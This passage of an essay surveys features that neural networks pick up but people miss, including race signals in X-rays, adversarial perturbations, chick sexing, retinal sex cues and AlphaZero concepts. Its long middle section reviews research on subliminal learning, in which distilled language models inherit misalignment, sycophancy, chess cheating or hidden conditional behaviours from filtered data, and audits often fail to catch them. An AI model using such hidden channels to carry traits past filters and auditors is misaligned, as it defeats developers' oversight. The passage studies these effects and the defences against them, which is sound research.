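Results differ for other kinds of scan. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks attended mostly to regions outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was weaker, carried over poorly to other hospitals, and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. These networks may have no "race feature" in common.

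The label "imperceptible" may only partly fit this signal. A radiologist can see body fat and how a patient was positioned, but nobody can correctly weight and combine many such cues by eye when each is only slightly related to race. To the extent that the signal consists of such cues, it is compound. Part of it may still be invisible, since networks could predict race from high-pass-filtered images in which the radiologists recognised nothing.

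### What instruments can recover

The simplest remedy for a faint signal is to amplify it. An auditor who has both the original and the altered picture can subtract one from the other and multiply the difference to make the perturbation visible, as Veerabadran and colleagues did for their illustrations. The result usually still looks like noise, so the auditor learns where the change is and how large it is, but not why it affects the model.

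Ordinary data has no clean original to subtract, so the auditor can instead average many images of each class and compare the averages. In the pooling example, 1,000 images per class would not be enough, because the chance variation at each pixel would be more than twice the true difference. With 80,000 per class, the difference would be four times the chance variation, and turning up the contrast would reveal the pattern. The method works only if the signal is in the same place in every image, because a texture that moves with the subject averages away.

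Frequency filtering works better in that case because it separates a picture by fineness of detail rather than by location. The packing plant's ripple would appear as a single peak, and a classifier that relied on it would fail once a filter removed that frequency. Filtering did not isolate the race signal in this way, because that signal was present at every scale. The method can therefore rule out a narrow signal, but it does not show what a broad one consists of.

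Finding the cause is more useful when it gives researchers something to change. For example, once researchers suspected the acquisition settings, they could correct for them and measure the effect on diagnosis.

### Ordinary harm and deliberate attack

A model that can learn race does not necessarily use it to detect disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes evidence that such models may barely use it. In some diagnostic networks, the internal state differed only slightly between racial groups, by an amount similar to that in a network trained on everyday photographs. Gaps in diagnosis also tended to disappear after researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

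Other results suggest the opposite. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large medical model missed disease more often in Black and female patients than in others, and that these gaps were wider than those of radiologists. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined X-rays, skin images and eye scans. According to MIT News (2024), the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Something else might cause both sides of this correlation, so changing the signal is a better test. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* found that correcting for acquisition settings reduced the missed diagnoses, and *Drop the shortcuts* reports that varying the training images made race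 harder to detect and the results fairer.

This harm occurs on ordinary scans, without an attacker. An auditor can look for it by comparing error rates between groups of patients, even without knowing what the signal is. The comparison requires a record of each patient's group, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical datasets.

Average accuracy doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands attacks, so auditors need a different test. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 95% of photographs correctly, but none of them under attack. The auditor has to search for the most damaging small change, or rely on a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. How much this matters depends on who can alter the input. Zhou and Firestone note that a slight rotation or rescaling usually undoes the tiniest perturbations,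 which makes such perturbations a poor way to fool a car's camera. Someone who can edit the digital file just before the classifier receives it doesn't face that obstacle.

Adversarial training defends a network against attack by discouraging it from using features that a small change to the input can reverse, which lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four percentage points. It doesn't discourage features that survive small changes, so it may leave in place the harm that these features cause without an attack. The race signal in X-rays, for example, remained detectable after blurring, cropping and added noise.

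## Can readable text carry a signal that no reader notices?

A language model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait, even though a reader can see every character. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They trained one model on lists of numbers that another model had written, and the first model began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

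Subliminal learning arises in distillation, a common practice in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Distillation can produce a cheaper version of a large model or pass on a skill. Developers often filter the teacher's text first to remove anything they don't want the student to learn, but in subliminal learning the student picks up the teacher's trait despite the filter.

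### Owls in the numbers

The teacher and student both started as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a standing instruction that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter removed replies that broke the required format of numbers and punctuation, which were between 23% and 38% of the total, depending on the teacher. The researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining replies and fine-tuned the student (trained it further) on them, without the instruction about owls.

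Before fine-tuning, the model named the owl in 12% of its answers to 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. Afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction produced no comparable shift, and numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make the model name the owl more often. The researchers got similar results for four other animals and five trees. Short computer programs in place of numbers also produced similar results, after the researchers removed every program that contained the animal's name or that GPT-4.1 flagged as alluding to it.

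A favourite animal is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, one that gives hostile or dangerous answers. They made it by training GPT-4.1 on programs with security flaws, which earlier research had found to make models behave badly on many unrelated subjects. This time they also filtered out 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some called for crime and violence. The original GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers, and students of well-behaved teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

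In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. The filter removed 56% of this teacher's solutions because they had a wrong answer or looked even slightly misaligned. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned.

### Searching for a hidden meaning

The numbers are unlikely to have contained references to owls that the filter missed, since the replies used only 16 different characters, none of them letters. Cloud and colleagues read the most frequent replies and found no sign of the trait. They also asked a language model to identify the trait from the data, and it did no better than chance. When they put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's answers about animals did not reliably change, even when the prompt held the whole dataset.

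A statistical test gave much the same result. In the replication study *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.5.

One list therefore reveals almost nothing. But if that small edge is real and the lists are independent, they can be pooled, as with faint pixels, and the average score of 10,000 lists would be more than ten standard deviations from the average for ordinary lists. An auditor who could compare the dataset with ordinary lists from the same model could tell that it was unusual, but not that it had anything to do with pandas.

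Researchers disagree about which statistical pattern matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Although their order was meaningless, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's lists, the effect also became much weaker. Frequencies therefore carry much of the signal in some models, while in others most of it depends on order.

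### Why imitation brings the trait along

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, so changing them to make it name owls more often can also slightly change the numbers it writes. Cloud and colleagues prove that training on those numbers tends to reproduce the original change.

Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training the teacher to favour owls moves its weights by a small amount d. For an input x, the teacher's outputs then change by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) records how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step, s, is approximately

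s = η · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] d

where η is a positive number that depends on the step size and E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between the two movements is

s · d = η · E[‖J(x)d‖²] ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. It moves at right angles only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates. Otherwise, a small enough step also improves the student at whatever the teacher was trained to do, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

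A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0, the model's "number" output is u + v, and its "owl" output is u. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student trained to match only the number output adjusts both weights equally and stops at u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. It now matches the teacher's number output exactly and has half the teacher's owl output.

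Suppose a second model computes its number output in the same way, but its owl output is u − v. Training on the same number again moves both weights to 0.5, so its owl output stays at 0. The same training data therefore changes only the first model's owl output.

The theorem applies to a teacher that acquired its trait through a small training step and a student that takes one step towards the teacher's full output. The experiments used many steps and filtered samples of text. The owl teacher also got its trait from an instruction, though Cloud and colleagues replicated the animal results with teachers they had trained rather than instructed. The theorem gives a good reason to expect transfer but does not predict how much.

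It also suggests that teacher and student need a common starting point, and the first experiments supported this. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed the favourite animals of GPT-4.1 nano students, but not reliably those of students based on the Chinese model Qwen2.5. Among different OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and these reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an early summary of the research, therefore stated that the effect occurs only when the two models share a base.

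That rule now looks too strict. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, and found some transfer in every category, though it was usually much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so an auditor cannot assume that using a different base model prevents transfer.

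### What the student learns

The theorem does not identify what changes inside a language model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the change is mainly a shift along a single direction in the internal state. They measured the average shift that the owl-style instruction caused in the teacher's state, and found that fine-tuning shifted the student's state in a similar direction. Cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in the student removed more than half of the behaviour.

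This account explains why some animals transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues added each animal's direction to an untrained model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. Across 16 animals, this frequency predicted which preferences a student would pick up, with a correlation of about 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the direction nor training a student worked. Tang and colleagues found a similar link in Pythia, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher favoured the animal.

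Blank and colleagues describe two attempts by other researchers to find the signal in the text. Zur and colleagues suggested that some numbers are tied to some animal words, so that making a number more likely also makes the animal word more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without those numbers, and traced it to the few places where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. A signal in so few places may help explain why most demonstrations have needed tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats this as a problem of recovering a direction from noisy measurements.

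The most sceptical account is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues have since produced transfer in Pythia by training all the weights, so the effect does not require LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the opening instruction. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out. An auditor whose test uses the wrong opening instruction could therefore miss the trait.

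The size of the effect also varies widely between models. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen showed a strong effect, Gemma a weaker one and Ministral almost none. Training on one teacher's numbers raised the share of Qwen's answers that named Donald Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen name those animals less often than a control did.

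### A property of the text and the model together

Subliminal signals do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of non-human feature. People can see the digits without an instrument, so the signal is not hidden the way a change of one brightness level is. But they would probably still fail the perception test if asked to sort owl lists from ordinary ones. They might learn to do it with feedback, but Cloud and colleagues only inspected the data and did not train anyone to sort it.

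In Pythia, much of the signal passes the statement test. A table of how often each number occurs describes this part of the signal exactly and in familiar concepts, so this part is compound, although applying the table takes software. But a description of the frequencies would contain nothing about owls. The connection between the numbers and owls lies in the weights of a particular model, as in the example with u and v.

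The feature "makes the reader favour owls" therefore depends on both the text and the model that trains on it. Perturbations that fool image classifiers are less tied to one network, since many also work on networks of other designs. For subliminal learning, an auditor who runs the four tests would need piles of text-and-model pairs, because even a close reading of the text does not reveal which model will train on it.

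One way to look for such a signal is to calculate how a text would change a model's weights or internal state, without training the model on it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, did this with text from teacher models whose internal state they had pushed in a known direction. The calculated changes correlated with that direction, a result Hadley and Gultepe consider promising for auditing data. But an auditor would not normally know the direction in advance, and would still have to work out what it meant.

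### Audits that work in one place and fail in another

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the route a signal takes through a model determines which audits work. Madl distinguishes the output layer, which turns the final internal state into a probability for each possible next word, from the "body", the rest of the network.

| Route of the signal | Test case | Screen before training | Scan after training |
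|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a toy network | Recognising digits | Predicts transfer | Not the subject of the test |
| Output layer of a language model | Preference for one word | Unreliable | Finds the word |
| Body of a language model | Conditional sycophancy | Too weak to use | Detects something unusual but not what it is |

The toy network classifies handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that do not represent any digit. A student trained only to match its teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise still gets better at recognising digits. Madl's screen is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step (s in the formulas above) and the teacher's earlier movement (d). An auditor with access to the teacher and its starting weights can calculate this cosine before the student trains. Across 54 kinds of noise, the cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with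 the student's eventual accuracy.

Madl also used the screen to predict accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by about six percentage points on average. Madl had expected little transfer from one kind, which contained only fine detail, but the screen predicted 81.5% accuracy and the student reached 82.5%.

The second case is a language model's preference for a single word, such as "seven" or a brand name. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, with the preferred word left out of the training target, but still became more likely to use that word. For ten brand names, the probability rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its starting value.

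The signal passes through the output layer, where each word has its own direction. Related words have overlapping directions, so a student model that learns to make "eight" and "nine" more likely also makes "seven" more likely. Elhage and colleagues described the same kind of interference between features, but here it occurs between words. Separately trained models develop similar patterns of overlap, so the signal can pass between models with different starting weights.

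Madl's screen measures whether two movements from a common starting point agree, which is the wrong thing to measure for this route. In one Pythia model, it separated words that transferred from words that did not with an AUC of 0.94, but in a Qwen model its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Even in Pythia, when Madl gave the student different starting weights, the score fell but the transfer did not. An auditor who took the low score as a sign of safety would have been wrong in all eight settings Madl tested.

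Scanning the finished student works much better. The auditor compares its word probabilities with those of students that have no trait, and looks for the word whose probability has risen most abnormally. The scan detected affected students with an AUC above 0.99 in both model families. The preferred word was among the top five candidates every time in the main test and 80% of the time in a larger set of runs. Once the auditor knows the word, they can remove the preference by reducing the overlap between the word's direction and those of its neighbours, with little effect on the rest of the model.

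Neither method was enough for conditional sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever factual claim a user makes. Madl measured it as the rise in agreement with false claims minus the rise in agreement with true ones, so that a general habit of agreeing would cancel out. The training target left out words that express agreement or correction, but about 63% of the teacher's effect still reached the student.

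In this case, the signal travels mainly through the body of the network. Madl showed this by swapping the output layers of the student and the original model, and the sycophancy stayed with the student's body. The screen gave a weakly positive score that did not track the amount of transfer. The scan flagged something unusual, but the behaviour did not correspond to any one word, and suppressing the words it picked out made no difference. Further attempts to expose or block hidden conditional behaviour without knowing what it was also failed.

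In all these audits, the auditor was assumed not to know what to look for. Someone who suspected sycophancy could test for it by making false claims to the model and recording its answers, which is how Madl measured it. Such direct testing would not help find a behaviour that nobody had thought of, or one that appears only under an unknown condition.

The evidence comes from small models. The single-word tests used models of up to 6.9 billion weights, and the sycophancy tests used models of up to 4 billion and only about 20 held-out facts. The training setup also differs from that of the owl experiment. Madl left selected words out of the target, but the sycophancy prompts still contained factual claims, so the data was related to the behaviour. Madl presents the negative results as failures of the audits tried so far, not as proof that no audit could work.

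### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Rewriting the training text is an unreliable defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive a faithful paraphrase. Developers who know which trait they want to block can limit the student's movement in that trait's direction during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% this way, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

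Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, address the harder case in which nobody knows the trait. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each, and compare how the weights change. Useful skills should vary between tasks, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in each copy to a similar extent. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

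S⁻¹m

where m is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary between tasks. If the directions vary independently, this divides the average change along each direction by its variance.

Suppose three copies move by 2, 8 and 5 along a direction for some skill, and by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 along the trait's direction. The average movement is five times larger for the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.8 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

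Egan and colleagues tested the method with ten tasks, including number lists, maths and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the copy trained on the tenth, which suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. When they greatly exaggerated the movement instead, the animal appeared in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about capital cities. An auditor could therefore identify the trait without having to guess it first.

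The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model with seven billion weights, and only on animal preferences that the teacher had in every task. A trait that appears only under certain conditions might not leave the same mark on every copy.

Such traits can pass through number lists too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, but not when it contained a man's. A student trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's. In another experiment, a student tried to cheat in 58.3% of its chess games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The transfer was partial and sensitive to the setup. Neither behaviour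 had any visible connection with the numbers.

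## Which features could people learn once someone pointed them out?

Researchers saw nothing unusual in the number lists that made a model favour owls, but they had not practised sorting them. With practice, or a hint about where to look, people can learn to use a feature they had missed for years. A well-known example comes from poultry farming.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because males eat feed but don't lay eggs. A rooster's comb takes about a month to appear, so hatcheries employ professional sexers. A sexer presses open the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

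Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the visual cue that distinguishes male chicks from females. Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find it in a published set of pictures, and failed. The researchers then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw a simple difference: the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Some sexers could already partly describe it, calling males "round" and females "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a diagram of the difference. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

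To test the cue, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and staff at two universities to judge 18 pictures, half of which showed males. At one university, participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where the bead was and which shapes to look for. Everyone judged the pictures again in a new order. The instructed group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the uninstructed group's fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

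The novices did not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types. When the researchers weighted each picture by how often its type occurs, the expected scores were 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. Professionals can also press a live bird to see how the bead changes shape, and handling the bird is a separate skill that can't be learned from a sheet of paper.

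The scores on individual pictures are more informative than the totals. Before instruction, the correlation between the novices' scores on these pictures and the professionals' was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the two groups tended to find the same pictures difficult. This suggests that the sheet taught the novices much the same cue that the professionals used.

The cue does not cover the whole skill. The sexers estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months (range 1.5 to 3.5) to reach 95% accuracy, but years to learn the rare types in which the bead's shape is unclear. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand. By the four tests, most of the skill had looked like an unnamed feature until somebody wrote down a rule, and the rare types may still be unnamed.

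### Signs of sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs. Ophthalmologists had never learned to tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and they do no better than chance when they try.

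As with race in X-rays, the networks' success showed that a signal existed but not what it was. Poplin's maps of the regions that most affected a network's answer usually highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps don't show what the network responds to in those regions, which might be colour, shape or something else.

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) turned these vague hints into signs that people could measure. The researchers trained a network to predict sex from a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then mapped which parts of the photographs influenced its predictions, and altered photographs to make the network rate them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick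 tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper.

The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, each a measurable difference between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on 100 photographs that were new to the network, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and junctions. The vessels also covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

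The differences are small. Men's eyes had 351 vessel branches on average and women's had 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in both groups. The number of junctions was the most informative sign, and it differed by 0.30 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one man's eye and one woman's who always guessed that the eye with more junctions was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

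Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the signs. They showed 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with such pictures, and asked them to choose the man's eye. The participants then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. After that, they took the 100-pair test again, without feedback.

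| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after training. Both groups received the training, so the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of taking the test twice. The effect of repeating the test is probably small, since the novices who judged the chick pictures twice without instruction did not improve.

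A score on pairs is directly comparable with an AUC because both come from comparing pairs. By that comparison, the trained participants did about as well as the network that had suggested the signs, and far worse than Poplin's network.

The participants' score is also slightly higher than expected from the five signs. If the signs were independent, the best way of combining them would give about 65%, but they are not, since an eye with more branches usually has more junctions. The test photographs may have shown the signs unusually clearly, or the participants may have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody has yet written down.

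*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which a combination of other known measurements, including the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the arteries, did better, with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for chance results. Even if the figure is right, it is well below 0.97. The difference may come from signs that would be just as easy to teach, or from patterns spread too thinly for anyone to see.

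### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The chick and retina studies both ended with a written rule. It is also possible to teach a feature through examples alone, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did with four grandmasters. Their method starts from AlphaZero's own choices. Before making a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. If the preferred continuation follows a plan, some direction in the network's internal state may measure how far the plan has advanced. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v such that

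v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the internal state after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) is the state at the same point in a rejected one. Many directions may satisfy this, so the method favours one with most of its entries at zero. Some plans work by preventing something, and for these the inequality is reversed.

The search produced many directions, including some that matched familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

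The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They found no suitable student for 97.6% of the candidate concepts and discarded them.

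The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's internal states on positions from its own games and on positions from grandmasters' games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions of variation in each set. The novelty score is

error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this score was positive for every number of directions the researchers tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters. A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but people may still know the idea, since strong players may understand a plan that they rarely get to use.

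Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
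|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which does not match the scores. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so chance differences in difficulty between the sets could explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think top players are less prone to this. They had controlled for general improvement in the student network by training it on random positions, and the same comparison would have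 been useful for people. They describe the human study as a proof of concept.

Nobody has stated these concepts exactly, so they count as unnamed for now, but some may turn out to be compound if someone writes down the rule. The researchers describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In their example, most players would capture with a rook to press the attack on the black king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side. In a puzzle for another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The advanced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way.

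### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from puzzles because they share a board and a set of legal moves with the machine. People would need a way to refer to an unnamed feature of a language model before they could discuss it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining words for such features and training the words into the model, so that people and the model could use them in conversation. For example, a new word might stand for what the model treats as a "good" answer, which may differ from what people mean by good.

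A language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can therefore add a word by adding one more list. They write prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and pair each with a reply that shows the intended property. They then adjust only the new list and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the simplest version, the new embedding e is the one that minimises

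the average of −log p(y | x, e)

where x is a prompt containing the new word and p is the probability that the model gives to the desired reply y. The new word comes to mean whatever the desired replies have in common.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They trained seven new words on 700 questions and tested them on 100 others. They also asked the model twelve questions about what each word meant, and a larger model condensed the answers into one description. The researchers then put this description into the prompt in place of the word. If the description captured the word's meaning, it should change the model's replies as much as the word did.

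Each score is the percentage of the gap between ordinary replies and the training examples that the method closed. A score above 100% means the method overshot the examples.

| Property of the reply | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
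| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But the model was not their only source. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", the larger model may have relied on how often the word appeared in the answers instead of on the answers' content.

One of the synonyms was "lack", which Gemma produced for a word that the researchers had trained to elicit one-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably affect models but look odd or unrelated to people. A description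 can therefore pass the substitution test without helping anyone understand the feature.

These experiments are also a limited test of the original proposal. The researchers mostly taught human concepts to a machine, because they chose properties that people already understand, such as flattery and brevity. One exception was a word for replies that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference reply. That property depends on a machine's judgement and has no everyday name. With the new word, Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But no person tried to learn what the word meant, and naming a feature isn't enough for people to interpret it.

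### Predicting the machine's verdict

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) is about conversations in which a language model teaches a person how it works and adapts its explanations to what the person already knows. A convincing conversation is not enough to show that the person understands a feature. The person may be mistaken, and so may the model, because, as Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, models often do not know why they behave as they do. The paper therefore proposes a test based on prediction.

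In their notation, a concept is a function f that gives a verdict c for an input x and, where relevant, an output y:

c = f(x, y)

A person might learn to predict whether the model would refuse a request or rate an answer highly, or whether a particular neuron becomes active. After the lesson, they guess the result for new cases, and their understanding is measured by how often their guesses match the model's results. If nobody can obtain the model's results, Kim and colleagues would instead measure performance on a task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

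The test suits an auditor because it does not require a definition. The workers at the packing plant could pass it by judging the look of the skin near the stalk, even if they never agreed on a word for that look. The auditor should include equal numbers of apples with and without the feature, because if only 5% of the apples had it, a worker who always answered "absent" would be right 95% of the time.

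Testing people is slow and expensive, and Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could test language models instead while developing a method. Machine-only synonyms are a reason for caution, because a model acting as the pupil might learn well from the word "lack" and give a high score to a lesson that would baffle a person. Researchers would still need to test people to show that people can learn a feature.

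The earlier studies differ in how closely they meet this standard. The grandmasters had to match AlphaZero's moves, which is close to predicting a verdict. The participants in the retina study had to identify the patient's sex, so their scores show that they learned something true about eyes. The study did not test whether they could predict the network's answers, including its mistakes.

### What a failed lesson shows

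If people learn to recognise a feature, it was not beyond them, and at most it lacked a name. If they fail to learn it, that is much weaker evidence that it is beyond them. A minute's reading was enough to teach the difference between the chick pictures once somebody knew where to point, even though Biederman's two decades with them would have strongly suggested that it was unlearnable. The ophthalmologists had seen thousands of retinas, but nobody had asked them to guess the patients' sex and told them whether they were right.

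Whether people can learn a feature also depends on how long they train. Chick sexers needed months of full-time practice to reach 95% accuracy, at a rate of about a million birds a year. Researchers who gave volunteers only an afternoon with 300 chicks might have concluded that the task was impossible.

Small tests can also miss real learning. Suppose studying a chess concept raises a grandmaster's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 45%. With four puzzles before and four after, there is about a 40% chance that the score will stay the same or fall. Across 13 concepts, that would produce about five apparent failures, the number Schut and colleagues found, so those five concepts may have been just as learnable as the other eight.

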